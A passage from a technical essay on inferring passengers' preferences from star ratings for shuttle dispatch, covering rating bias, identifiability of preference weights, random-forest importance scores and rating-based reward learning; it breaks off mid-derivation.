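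For a dispatcher, fragile ratios are the more serious problem. The operator of the two-passenger shuttle already knows that passengers dislike waiting, but needs to know how many minutes of riding are as bad as a minute of waiting, which is a ratio. Suppose a long wait turns 5% of ratings from fives into ones, while a detour turns 20% of them from fives into fours. Each lowers the average by 0.2 stars, so they appear equally bad. But if the gap between four and five stars is half as wide as the other gaps, the wait is 1.75 times as bad as the detour. That spacing has a C of 0.14, below the average that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured. Collecting more ratings would make the estimated ratio more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

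Kaiser and Lepinteur mention two ways around the problem. One is to compare medians, whose ranking stays the same however the scale is stretched. This doesn't help much when nine in ten ratings are fives, because the median is five whatever the dispatcher does. The other, which they credit to Liu and Netzer, is to record how long people take to answer. People tend to decide faster when their satisfaction is far from the threshold between two ratings, so a passenger who taps five stars at once is probably happier than one who hesitates. A ride app could easily record response times, but passengers also hesitate because they are getting out of the car.

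### Stars and measured driving

Errors in real ratings are partly noise and partly bias. *Noise* varies from rating to rating and averages out. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, as the 90% example above implies, the standard error of the average is 0.08 stars for 100 ratings and 0.008 for 10,000. *Bias* pushes ratings consistently in one direction, so the average approaches the wrong value as the sample grows.

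Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, compared star ratings with phone-sensor data on driving from 7.8 million trips in Chicago in early 2017. The trips were on UberX, Uber's main service, and Chandar worked for Uber at the time. A highway trip involves less braking than a trip downtown, and riders may prefer it for other reasons, so the researchers controlled for the driver and for the type of trip, using 128 areas of origin, 128 destinations and 15 periods of the week.

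Riders' star ratings did reflect the quality of the ride. Riders gave lower ratings when the driver braked hard, accelerated hard or handled a phone, and they preferred a steady, medium speed. They disliked trips that took longer or went farther than Uber had estimated. Stanford University's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025) describes a later version of the study, which found that riders also wanted to be picked up and dropped off close to where they had asked.

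The effects were very small. Ratings fell by 0.023 stars for each one-standard-deviation increase in a trip's duration beyond the estimate, and by 0.004 stars for the same increase in hard braking. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, an operator needs about 4,700 of them for the duration effect to be twice its standard error, and about 160,000 for the braking effect. Miller and How's forest probably learned from far fewer ratings, but its simulated customers judged only the ride. A shared shuttle would probably show larger effects than UberX, because its detours make rides differ more.

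Riders also seem to judge much that the sensors don't measure. After drivers received a warning about low ratings, their ratings rose 0.11 stars above their earlier level. Their measured driving also improved, but that improvement should have added only 0.0006 stars. Athey and colleagues suggest that drivers may become friendlier or clean their cars when their ratings are low. Some of the rise may be luck, since drivers are more likely to get a warning after an unlucky run of strict riders.

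Riders differ considerably in how strictly they rate. Among riders and drivers with more than 20 trips each, the rider's identity accounted for 30% of the variance in ratings, the driver's for 5% and the type of trip for 4%. These differences between riders add noise if every dispatch rule serves the same mix of people, but they cause bias if strict raters live near a remote stop with long waits, because the operator will blame the waits for their low ratings. An operator who knows which rider left each rating can reduce both problems by comparing each rider's ratings with that rider's usual level.

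The remaining 63% of the variance includes unmeasured differences between rides, such as the driver's manner, and inconsistency, which means that the same person might rate the same ride differently on another day. The Uber data cannot separate the two because nobody rated a trip twice. The threshold model gives some idea of the size of the inconsistency. If a customer has an 88% chance of giving a ride five stars, two independent ratings of it will disagree about whether it deserves five 21% of the time. At a 50% chance they disagree half the time. (Actual repeat ratings would agree more often, because people remember what they said.)

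Inconsistency in ratings is noise, and more ratings average it out. But it also pulls the plain star averages of good and bad rides closer together, because an error can only lower a rating at the top of the scale and can only raise one at the bottom. The ordered logit model accounts for this if its assumptions about the noise are right.

### Who leaves a rating

Riders rated 29.8% of the Chicago trips. The share was about 60% in earlier versions of the app, which showed a rating screen after every trip. Athey and colleagues found signs that dissatisfied riders were more likely to respond. For instance, one standard deviation of extra duration raised the chance of a rating by half a percentage point.

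That difference is small, but selective rating biases the results, and a stronger tendency would bias them seriously. If 20% of customers are dissatisfied and half of them leave a rating, while only a quarter of satisfied customers do, then a third of the ratings come from dissatisfied customers, no matter how many ratings are collected.

Athey and colleagues deal with this by using the driving data to predict how riders would have rated every trip, including the unrated ones. They make these predictions with the kind of rating model a dispatcher would use. This corrects for long trips being overrepresented among the rated ones. It doesn't help if annoyed riders are more likely to respond than other riders whose trips had identical metrics, because the model learns only from riders who responded.

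Customers also select themselves before they travel. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people know part of their own taste before they buy, so a product with bad reviews attracts mainly people who are unusually fond of that kind of product. Readers can learn the product's quality if they allow for this and know enough about how earlier customers decided, but those who ignore it typically never do, however many reviews they see. If long waits drove away every shuttle rider who hates waiting, the patient riders who remained would rate long waits leniently, and the operator would conclude that waiting hardly matters.

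### Rising ratings

On a large online marketplace for freelance work, the average rating that employers gave workers rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. In the ordered logit model, the increase in perfect ratings means that satisfaction minus the five-star threshold grew by 2.4 units. The formula contains only that difference, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether employers became happier or the threshold fell.

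To separate the two explanations, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) compares nine months of public ratings with private scores for the same jobs, which the marketplace promised not to show to workers or other employers. The public ratings rose slightly, while the private scores fell.

They also trained a model to predict stars from the written comments of an early period and applied it to later comments. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over ten years, but the ratings predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. By this measure, lower standards account for 68% of the increase. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If written praise also became more generous, 68% is an underestimate. The figure depends on the method used. In an earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), the researchers attributed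 at least 35–45% of the increase to lower standards.

Employers seem to have inflated their ratings to avoid harming workers. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28% publicly gave that worker more than four stars. In March 2015 the marketplace began to publish averages of the private scores, in batches that kept workers from telling who had given which score. The private scores started to rise immediately, even though employers had little reason to fear retaliation.

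Riders have a similar reason to be kind. Uber sent drivers a first warning when their average fell below 4.6 and could eventually remove those below 4.4, so even a four-star rating counted against a driver. Quartz's *good luck leaving your uber driver less than five stars* observes that people who feel guilty about giving a person a bad review may not feel guilty about giving one to a toaster. Filippas and colleagues likewise expect less rating inflation when people rate products. This is a point in favour of Miller and How's driverless shuttle, whose passengers would have no driver to protect.

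Rating inflation biases comparisons over time. If ratings rise in the two years after an operator introduces a new dispatch rule, part of the rise may be due to lower standards, and the operator can't tell how much by collecting more ratings. Even a single customer's standards can drift. Running the old and new rules in alternate weeks largely removes the bias, because customers then judge both by nearly the same thresholds, but it doesn't restore the information lost when almost every rating is a five.

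### Prices and other causes

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, customers compare their satisfaction minus the price with the rating thresholds. A higher fare therefore lowers the rating that a given customer gives to a given ride, but it may still raise the average rating. Suppose half of the customers value a ride at 3 units and half at 1, the fare is 0.5, and the five-star threshold is 0 as before. The first group gives five stars 92% of the time and the second 62%, for an average of 77%. If the fare rises to 1.5, the second group stops riding and the first gives five stars 82% of the time. The share of five-star ratings therefore rises from 77% to 82%, although every customer is worse off.

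Fares distort comparisons between rides if they vary with the service, but not if they never change. If the operator charges more at busy times, when waits are also longest, customers' annoyance at the price will make a rating model without the fare overestimate how much they dislike waiting. A discount for sharing makes detours look less unpleasant than they are. Recording the fare and including it in the model corrects both biases.

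Other people also affect ratings. In 2017 Uber began to let riders on POOL, its shared service, choose from additional reasons when they gave fewer than five stars. Uber's *Updates to the Rating System* explains that if the reason was something like the route or another passenger's behaviour, the rating would not count towards the driver's average. Uber set these complaints aside because it wanted to judge drivers. A dispatcher would want to keep the complaints about the route and set aside those about the driver.

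Without stated reasons, the damage depends on how the causes of the ratings are distributed across rides. Rude drivers who are spread evenly across all kinds of ride only add noise. But if the most polite drivers work at rush hour, their manners will partly hide the effect of long waits on ratings. Talkative passengers cause a similar problem because they bother only people who share a vehicle, so a model may wrongly attribute their effect to extra stops. Stated reasons can help separate these causes, but Uber asked for them only below five stars, so if nine in ten ratings are fives, only the remaining tenth can come with a reason.

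## Inferring which factors customers care about

Most ratings come without a reason, so an operator who wants to know what customers value has to infer it from the stars and the service metrics. This can mean *predicting the stars*, which is working out how a customer would rate a ride with certain metrics, or *recovering the preference weights*, which is finding out how much each factor counts in the customer's satisfaction. A dispatcher needs only the predictions, while a manager considering building a shelter or buying another vehicle wants the weights. Even perfect predictions don't guarantee that a model has found the right weights.

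### Different weights, identical predictions

The shuttle's own metrics show why. Miller and How define service time as wait time plus ride time, and they include all three in the list of metrics. Suppose a customer's dissatisfaction is a weighted sum with weights of 0.2 on waiting, 0.2 on riding and 0.6 on service time. After a 4-minute wait and a 9-minute ride, it comes to 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.6 × 13 = 10.4. For a customer with weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, it comes to 0.8 × 4 + 0.8 × 9, which is also 10.4. The two customers agree about every other ride as well, because

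a × wait + b × ride + c × (wait + ride) = (a + c) × wait + (b + c) × ride.

Ratings can identify the sums a + c and b + c, which are both 0.8 here, but not the three separate weights. Collecting more ratings would therefore not reduce the operator's uncertainty about c.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) both add up to 1 and put all rides in the same order. The two sets of weights also fit the ratings equally well if the noise and the rating thresholds shrink by the same factor.

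Statistical software will usually report an answer anyway, but service time can appear either irrelevant or the only thing that matters, depending on the method. A program that drops redundant metrics may report weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, reports about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.53. The lasso, which penalizes absolute weights, reports 0, 0 and 0.8. The last two results assume that the penalty is tiny.

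All these sets of weights always lead a dispatcher to the same choice, because service time equals wait time plus ride time on every ride that any dispatch rule could produce.

The difference matters to a manager considering a heated shelter at the busiest stop. The shelter makes waiting more pleasant but doesn't get anybody to their destination sooner. If customers have weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, they dislike waiting itself, and a perfect shelter would remove 0.8 units of dissatisfaction per minute of waiting. If the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, they mostly dislike arriving late, and the same shelter would remove only 0.2. Ratings from a service without shelters can't be used to distinguish these cases, although the shelter is four times as valuable in the first.

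The manager can still reliably estimate how much worse a ride becomes if the wait is a minute longer. The answer is 0.8 with either set of weights, because a longer wait also lengthens the service time. Managers can often tell how much a change would improve or worsen a ride even when they can't tell how important a named factor is.

The list of metrics contains another exact linear dependence, because one metric is service time minus walking time. A linear model therefore cannot distinguish a customer who dislikes the service taking longer than walking from one who dislikes long service times but tolerates them more when the walk would be long.

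Most metrics overlap less than this. More stops usually mean a longer ride, but distance and traffic also affect the ride time, so enough ratings will separate the two weights. This can take many ratings, however. In a linear regression with two metrics whose correlation is ρ, an operator needs 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many ratings as with uncorrelated metrics to estimate each weight equally precisely. That is about 5 times as many for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many for 0.99. Miller and How's forest probably learned from roughly 1,260 ratings. That many would give the operator only as much precision as 240 ratings with uncorrelated metrics if the correlation were 0.9, or 25 if it were 0.99.

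### Curved preferences

The tie between wait, ride and service time is exact only if satisfaction is linear. Suppose dissatisfaction is instead the sum of three curves,

f(wait) + g(ride) + h(wait + ride).

If h is curved, the effect of an extra minute of waiting depends on how long the ride is, which f and g can't produce. With h(t) = t², for instance, the total contains the term 2 × wait × ride. In general, the mixed second derivative of the sum with respect to wait and ride is h″(wait + ride), so we can infer h's curvature from ratings, but not its slope, because adding a straight line to h and subtracting it from f and g changes no predictions. The inference also requires the right latent scale, since squaring a plain sum of wait and ride would also produce a wait × ride term.

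The simulated customers on the MIT campus had curved preferences of this kind. Their formula divides each delay by the time that riding could have saved, so the fraction for service is also the sum of the fractions for waiting and detours. Miller and How convert each fraction into one of five steps, which partly breaks the tie. If sub-ratings instead fell along a straight line, the tie would remain for anyone who didn't already know the formula.

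Suppose riding could save each of two customers 10 minutes. One waits 5 minutes and has a 3-minute detour, while the other waits 8 minutes and rides directly. Both lose 80% of the saving. The step sizes assumed earlier give the following sub-ratings.

| | Wait 5, detour 3 | Wait 8, no detour |
|---|---|---|
| Wait sub-rating | 5 | 3 |
| Ride sub-rating | 5 | 5 |
| Service sub-rating | 3 | 3 |
| Stars if only service time counts | 3 | 3 |
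| Stars if wait and ride count equally | 5 | 4 |

Ratings of these two rides would show whether the customers care about service time as such. But when a ride loses less than half of the possible saving, all three time sub-ratings are 5, so the stars can't be used to infer how the customer weights them. Good service therefore produces rather poor data about what customers want, and the high average ratings in the simulation suggest that this was the case for many rides.

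Curvature helps only if the fitted model can represent it. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied people who score several criteria and then give an overall rating. They proved that fitting a linear model to a curved preference can make the less important of two criteria look more important, even if the ratings contain no noise. The linear model can also assign unequal weights to criteria that people treat identically.

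For example, suppose customers are satisfied only if the wait and the ride are both short, so neither factor is more important than the other. Out of 100 trips, 20 have a short wait, 50 have a short ride, and 10 have both. The 10 satisfied customers are half of those who had a short wait but only a fifth of those who had a short ride. A linear regression gives a short wait a weight of 0.5 and a short ride a weight of 0.2, and a manager would conclude that waiting matters two and a half times as much.

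If the operator shortened a random long wait tomorrow, the chance of satisfying that customer would rise by 0.5, as the weight on short waits implies. But that weight is high because short rides are common in this fleet, so a short wait is usually the only condition missing. If the operator made most waits short, the weight on short rides would rise, even though customers' preferences hadn't changed.

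### Reading weights from an ordered regression

The ordered logit model, with its hidden satisfaction and rating thresholds, is the most direct way to estimate weights from stars. For the shuttle, it works like this:

1. Write satisfaction as u = −(β₁ × wait + β₂ × ride + β₃ × stops), leaving out service time because its weight isn't identifiable.
2. Start with rough guesses for the weights and thresholds, and calculate how probable the model makes each recorded rating.
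3. Add up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Adjust the weights and thresholds to reduce the total, and repeat until it stops falling.
4. Divide one weight by another to find the exchange rate between two factors.

If the weight on waiting is 0.30 and the weight on riding is 0.10, a minute of waiting is as bad as three minutes of riding. The dispatcher of the two-passenger shuttle needed this ratio. A single weight is harder to interpret because it is measured relative to the noise. Customers with twice as much random variation in their moods would have weights half as large, even if they made the same trade-off.

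The ratio of the weights can be very uncertain even when the weights look fairly precise. If the 95% confidence interval for the weight on riding runs from 0.02 to 0.18, a minute of waiting could be worth between 1.7 and 15 minutes of riding, even if we ignore uncertainty about the weight on waiting.

The model also assumes that a factor has the same effect at every rating threshold. With a weight of 0.30, an extra minute of waiting multiplies both the odds of getting five stars and the odds of getting at least two by e^(−0.3), or 0.74. Real customers may take off the fifth star for a slightly long wait but give one star only if they miss a class. An operator can check the assumption by fitting one model for whether a ride gets five stars and another for whether it gets at least two. If the two models' weights differ a lot, a single set of weights can't describe the customers.

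Afsharrad and colleagues found that a program fitting weights and thresholds together can increase them forever. If the model already places every example between the correct thresholds, multiplying all the weights and thresholds by 10 makes the recorded answers even more probable. Adding a penalty for large thresholds stops this. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the ratio between any two of them.

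Learned thresholds also protect the weights from some errors in the ratings. In language-model experiments, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one level to imitate badly calibrated judges. Even when they shifted every label, the average score on a test of reward models stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. For the shuttle, this suggests that customers who are uniformly one star stricter would mainly change the estimated thresholds, not the exchange rate between waiting and riding.

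### Importance scores in a random forest

A random forest doesn't assign each metric a weight, so analysts often calculate an *importance score* for each metric instead. Two versions are common. *Impurity importance* adds up, over all the trees, how much the questions about a metric improved the separation between high and low ratings. *Permutation importance* measures how much worse the forest's predictions get when the analyst shuffles that metric's values among the customers.

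Both scores become misleading when metrics overlap. Suppose customers care only about service time. A forest that considers three randomly chosen metrics out of eleven at each split can use service time at only 27% of splits. At the others, it has to use a substitute such as wait or ride time, and the impurity score credits the substitute. Customers then appear to care a little about every metric related to time.

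Shuffling has a different problem. When an analyst shuffles service time, the forest can still make nearly the same predictions from wait and ride time. Service time therefore gets a low score, even though it is all that customers care about.

We can calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose a model predicts ratings from one metric with variance σ² and weight β. Shuffling the metric increases the average squared error by 2β²σ². If we add an exact copy of the metric to the data and the model divides the weight equally between the two, shuffling one copy increases the error by 2(β/2)²σ². This is a quarter of the original increase, so the metric's measured importance falls by 75%.

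Removing a metric and retraining the forest is no better here. The analyst could remove service time, wait time or ride time and lose almost no accuracy, because the other two would replace it. It would then look as if customers don't care about time at all. A better approach is to shuffle or remove all the time metrics together and report one score for the group.

Even a correct importance score can't be used as a preference weight. It doesn't measure how much of one metric customers would trade for another, and it depends on how much the metric varied in the data. If the base policy kept every wait between 5 and 6 minutes, waiting would score close to zero even if customers hated it. If a manager then let waits grow because of the low score, those customers would give lower ratings.

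Miller and How don't report importance scores. They conclude that the forest learned which metrics mattered because its dispatch rule earned ratings within 0.5% of those earned by rules with the correct focus. This result is good evidence that the forest predicted well enough to choose rides, but it doesn't show that the forest identified the factors. A forest that used only waiting and riding times might have earned the same ratings from customers who cared about service time.

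An operator can use a forest to estimate the exchange rate between wait time and ride time by comparing its predictions for complete rides. The operator adds two minutes to the wait of a typical ride, updates service time and everything else that depends on the wait, and records how far the average predicted rating falls. The operator then finds how much longer the ride would have to be to produce the same fall. Updating the dependent values avoids the impossible combinations that ordinary shuffling often creates, such as a 3-minute wait and a 5-minute ride with a service time of 20 minutes.

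### Rating-based reinforcement learning

Ordered regression and random forests usually score a ride as a whole. Reinforcement learning programs often learn a reward for each moment instead, which helps identify which actions helped. On a shuttle, for example, each minute of waiting could have a reward of −0.3, each minute on board −0.1 and each stop −0.5. The total for a ride is its *return*. (Many programs also discount later rewards, which we can ignore for a short ride.) Service time needs no separate reward here, so the tie between the three time metrics doesn't arise.

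White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for learning such rewards from ratings of short video clips:

1. A neural network assigns a reward to every moment, and the program adds these up to get each clip's return.
2. The program rescales the returns so that the worst rated clip has R = 0 and the best has R = 1.
3. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bands, one for each rating class, with boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, B₂ and so on up to 1.
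4. It calculates the probability that a person would put the clip in class i.
5. It adjusts the network to make the ratings that people actually gave more probable.

The probability in step 4 is

Q(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)),

where k describes how consistent the raters are. The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only if R lies inside the band, so that band gets the highest probability. The loss for one rating is −log Q for the class that the person chose.

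For example, with five equal bands and k = 30, a clip with R = 0.7 is in the middle of the four-star band. The formula gives it a 62% chance of four stars, 19% each for three and five, and 0.5% for two. The loss is 0.5 if the person gives four stars, 1.7 if they give three, and 11.3 if they give one.

White and colleagues choose the boundaries so that each band contains as many clips as people put in that class. If people gave one star to 3 clips out of 100, the first boundary lies halfway between the third- and fourth-lowest returns. This allows for strict and lenient raters, but the boundaries move whenever the network's estimates change.

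In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers object that this loss ignores the order of the classes and penalises every misclassification equally. The objection is too strong, since the loss in the example above is far larger for a one-star rating than for a three-star rating. Their alternative adds a second loss that treats ratings as numbers, and it consistently outperformed the original in six simulated control tasks. That is a good reason to try it, but the improvement may be due more to the extra numerical information than to any failure of the original loss to respect the order.

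A more serious limitation is that the loss doesn't distinguish between clips in the same class. For a middle band, the probability is highest near the centre, so training pulls all four-star clips towards the same return. For the top band, the probability keeps rising until R = 1, so training pushes all five-star clips towards the maximum. If nine in ten shuttle rides get five stars, training provides little information about what makes one good ride better than another. White and colleagues acknowledge that very uneven classes can harm learning.

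They tested the method with 20 people who had no experience with the tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of a simulated robot and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. On two tasks with a built-in score, robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

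However, this study used only two classes, good and bad. The evidence about larger numbers of classes comes mainly from simulated raters and from one of the researchers, who rated clips of a running robot on scales with two to eight levels. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. Five stars is within that range, but three training runs by one expert are weak evidence about passengers.

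### Learning from ranks

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes R4, a method that needs no boundaries. At each step, the program draws one example from each rating class and ranks the examples by their predicted returns. The loss is the average squared difference between an example's predicted rank and its rating class, with both counted from zero.

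Suppose the program draws five rides rated one to five stars, and their predicted returns are −12, −9, −10, −6 and −4. Their ranks are 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4, while their classes are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The loss is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4. To reduce it, the program has to raise the return of the three-star ride relative to the two-star ride. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to another, so the program can't use them to work out which way to adjust the rewards. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly as the returns approach each other.

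Kharyal and colleagues prove a theorem about what this procedure can learn. They assume that the ratings contain no noise, that the true reward function is one the model can represent and that the soft ranks equal the real ones. Then the reward functions with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that satisfy

class of ride A < class of ride B ⟹ return of ride A < return of ride B

for every pair of rides in the data.

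If a function puts the classes in the right order, every draw produces the correct ranks, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every possible draw, the function must order any two rides from different classes correctly, because some draw contains both. The true function always belongs to this set of zero-loss functions. No method can narrow the set further without extra assumptions, because every function in it fits the ratings perfectly.

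The set can be quite large. Consider a customer with a linear preference who gives these ratings, with times in minutes:

| Stars | Wait | Ride |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |

Let a minute of waiting be as bad as ρ minutes of riding. The five-star ride must be better than the four-star ride, so 3ρ + 5 < 2ρ + 10 and ρ is below 5. The four-star ride must be better than the three-star ride, so 2ρ + 10 < 6ρ + 7 and ρ is above 0.75. The other ratings don't narrow this range, so a minute of waiting could be as bad as anywhere from 0.75 to 5 minutes of riding.

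Suppose the dispatcher must choose between a 4-minute wait with a 9-minute ride and a 2-minute wait with a 13-minute ride. The first is better if ρ is below 2 and the second if ρ is above 2, so the ratings don't determine the choice. This ambiguity is much worse than the tie between wait, ride and service time, where all the possible weights lead to the same decision. More ratings would help here, especially of rides close to the border between two classes, but only because we assumed the preference is linear.

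Without that assumption, the theorem leaves the order within each class open. Suppose 100 rides get 90 fives, 4 fours, 2 threes, 1 two and 3 ones. Of the 4,950 pairs of rides, 4,015 (81%) have equal ratings, so the ratings don't order them.

Order alone is also not enough for a shared vehicle, because the dispatcher has to add up the satisfaction of several people. Whether a five-star ride and a two-star ride are better than two three-star rides depends on the spacing between the stars, which can't be inferred from noise-free ratings.

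Real ratings can reveal more than the perfect ones in the theorem, because their noise carries information about how close a ride is to a threshold. Kharyal and colleagues analyse noisy ratings in an appendix and find that their loss favours ranks that match the average rating a ride would receive. R4 should therefore learn the right order if better rides have higher average ratings. But this analysis omits the effect of drawing one example from each class, which matters when classes are small. If the data contain only one two-star ride, that ride appears in every draw, so one customer's bad mood can have a disproportionate influence.

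### R4 with human raters

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people. Seven rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged robot learning to hop. People could choose their own scale and extend it if they saw something worse than their lowest rating. They used 4 to 12 classes. For each person and task, the researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings, then used the models to train robots.

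R4 did considerably better than White and colleagues' method on both tasks. Its average final score was −27.7 against −44.6 for the arm, where the best possible score is zero, and 1,410 against 724 for the hopping robot. These differences are large compared with the variation between people, and R4 did almost as well when trained on human ratings as on simulated ones. People also found the work easy, with an average workload of about 2 out of 7.

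The study's results suggest that 100 ratings from one person can be enough to train a useful reward model, even when the ratings are messy. Some people put only one clip in a class, and many gave different ratings to clips with similar built-in scores. The finding would be very encouraging for a small shuttle service if it carried over.

This result may not carry over to a shuttle service. The researchers told people that slow, controlled movements were better than fast ones and that several hops were better than one. The experiment therefore tested whether people could apply a standard they were given, rather than whether a program could discover an unknown one. The built-in score was a reasonable measure of success because it largely agreed with those instructions, but no such score exists for passengers. Most participants worked in AI or other areas of computing. The clips they watched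 ranged from hopeless to excellent, whereas a working shuttle service would mostly produce good rides.

### Small prediction errors and large differences in preferences

The survey by Levinger and colleagues is closer to the shuttle's problem, because they asked people about rides without telling them what to value. They recruited 414 people online and used four answers from each of the 257 they kept, or 1,028 answers. Each question described a private ride and then a shared ride to the same destination. On average, people rated the private rides 5.01 out of seven and the shared rides 4.41.

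The shared ride took one to four times as long as the private one, and the private fare was 1.1 to 4 times the shared fare. The researchers drew these two factors independently, which gives this design an advantage over ordinary ride data. On a real service, bigger detours often come with bigger discounts, so it's hard to tell how customers feel about each. Here the researchers could have estimated how customers trade time against money with little confusion between the two, but they used the answers only to train a prediction model and didn't report what it implied about the importance of each factor.

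They compared a linear model with neural networks of increasing depth. These are the typical errors, in points on the seven-point scale:

| Model | Error on training answers | Error on validation answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| One hidden layer | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| Two hidden layers | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.48 | 1.79 |

A hidden layer is a set of intermediate calculations between the inputs and the prediction. The network with the most hidden layers fitted its training answers best and predicted new answers worst, a typical sign of overfitting. Levinger and colleagues chose the network with two hidden layers, whose error rose to 1.75 on the final test answers. They don't give a test error for the linear model or for a model that always guesses the average. If the answers were spread evenly over seven levels, always guessing the middle would have an error of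 2.0, so even the best network may not have explained much.

The similar squared validation errors of the linear model (3.01) and the network (2.88) don't show that the two learned nearly the same preferences, because most of the error may be noise that no model could remove. If noise contributes 2.8 to both, the error due to wrong preferences is 0.21 for the linear model and 0.08 for the network, which is about 60% less. If noise contributes only 1.0, the network's error from wrong preferences is about 6% lower. The published errors are compatible with both cases, and the small gap between the models could also be due to chance.

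Kitch and Shah found this pattern in a much larger set of real ratings, hundreds of thousands of hotel reviews from Tripadvisor. Guests gave one to five stars to six criteria, such as cleanliness and location, and to the stay as a whole. Their method assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. It uses held-out reviews to set how closely the fitted function should resemble a linear one. Compared with linear regression, it reduced the avoidable part of the error by as much as 69%. But the improvement was modest compared with the noise, so an analyst who looked only at the total error might have thought the choice of model hardly mattered.

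In simulations where the overall score depended on the worst criterion, Kitch and Shah's method estimated the preference more accurately than linear regression, and its advantage grew with the amount of data. Linear regression's error was about 1.2 times as large with 50 ratings and more than 13 times as large with 1,000. When the true preference was linear, the two methods were about equally accurate. An operator with many ratings therefore risks little by using a method that allows for nonlinear preferences. But hotel guests rated each criterion themselves, whereas a shuttle operator has only minutes and stops and must also learn how customers feel about those.

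The comparison of dispatch methods by Levinger and colleagues doesn't show whether their network had found the right preferences either, because they used the same network to score every method. A fairer test would have been to train a second model on other people's answers and score the methods with it.

Finally, a better estimate of what people want doesn't always lead to better decisions. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) used an ordered logit model to learn rewards from simulated ratings, and measured the accuracy of the rewards separately from the success of the resulting policies. One experiment, in a small grid world with a cliff, compared 64 ratings with a single demonstration of good behaviour. The reward function learned from the ratings was closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.59 against 0.65 for the demonstration. But the resulting policy scored only 41, against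 80 for the policy based on the demonstration, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a nearly optimal policy scores 100. The distance measures accuracy over the whole grid, but a few errors at the places where a policy has to choose can make it fail.

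## When correlated features can replace a missing one

A model can predict ratings well from several overlapping metrics without identifying which ones customers care about. A different problem arises when the data omit the metric that matters. Miller and How tested this case by withholding distance from the forest. Customers who cared mostly about distance still gave the learned rule 4.96 stars, against 4.97 for the best fixed strategy. They conclude that the forest can learn a preference from metrics that only correlate with the one customers care about. It did in their simulation, but there the ride times contained almost all the information that distance would have added.

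### Why ride time could replace distance

The simulated customers judged distance by the fraction (d − d₀)/d₀, where d is the distance they travelled on board and d₀ is the length of the direct route. The forest still had the ratio of the ride time t to the direct driving time t₀. If a vehicle always drives at the same speed, distance is proportional to time, so

(d − d₀)/d₀ = t/t₀ − 1.

A ride that takes 30% longer than the direct trip then also covers 30% more distance. A decision tree can therefore split the customers on the time ratio and get the same groups it would get from the distance ratio.

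The campus vehicles actually had two speeds, 11 metres per second on streets and 4 on paths. The general relation is

d/d₀ = (t/t₀) × (v/v₀),

where v is the average speed of the ride and v₀ that of the direct trip. The forest could even estimate v₀, because the walking time was still among its metrics and gives a good idea of the direct distance. Only v was missing. The ratio v/v₀ could in principle be anything from 0.36 to 2.75, but it stays close to 1 if detours use about the same mix of streets and paths as direct routes.

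The fixed strategies suggest that it did stay close to 1. The ride-time strategy ignores distance, yet it earned 4.97 from customers who cared about distance. This made the test fairly easy, because a dispatcher could please those customers just by keeping rides short, and the forest could learn to do that without any distance data.

### Two detours with the same times

The two speeds are enough to construct a case where the forest must fail. Suppose the direct trip is 400 metres of campus path, and the shuttle can take one of two detours to drop off another passenger on the way.

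| | Direct trip | Path detour | Street detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres of path | 400 | 440 | 200 |
| Metres of street | 0 | 0 | 660 |
| Ride time | 100 s | 110 s | 110 s |
| Ride time / direct time | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Extra distance | 0% | 10% | 115% |

If the wait is the same, the two detours are identical on all ten metrics the forest still has. But customers give the lowest distance rating to any trip more than 50% longer than the direct route, so the street detour gets one star for distance. With the step sizes assumed earlier, the path detour gets five. A model with only those ten metrics can't predict different ratings for the two rides, however flexible it is or however many ratings it is trained on.

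The model's prediction for both kinds of detour depends on how common each was in the training data. Suppose customers care only about distance, so they rate path detours 5 and street detours 1, and 95% of the rides with these times were path detours. The average rating is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.8. If the mix never changes, 4.8 is the right prediction on average, and the only loss is that the dispatcher can't avoid the occasional street detour. If a new dispatch rule makes half of these rides street detours, the average rating falls to 3.0, but the model still predicts 4.8.

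Optimisation can easily cause such a change. If the path detour takes 112 seconds and the street detour takes 110, a rule that has learned to predict more stars for shorter rides will choose the street every time.

To state the general conditions, let x be the recorded metrics and z the missing factor. With enough data, a model trained on the base policy's rides learns

û(x) = average of u(x, z) over the base policy's rides with metrics x.

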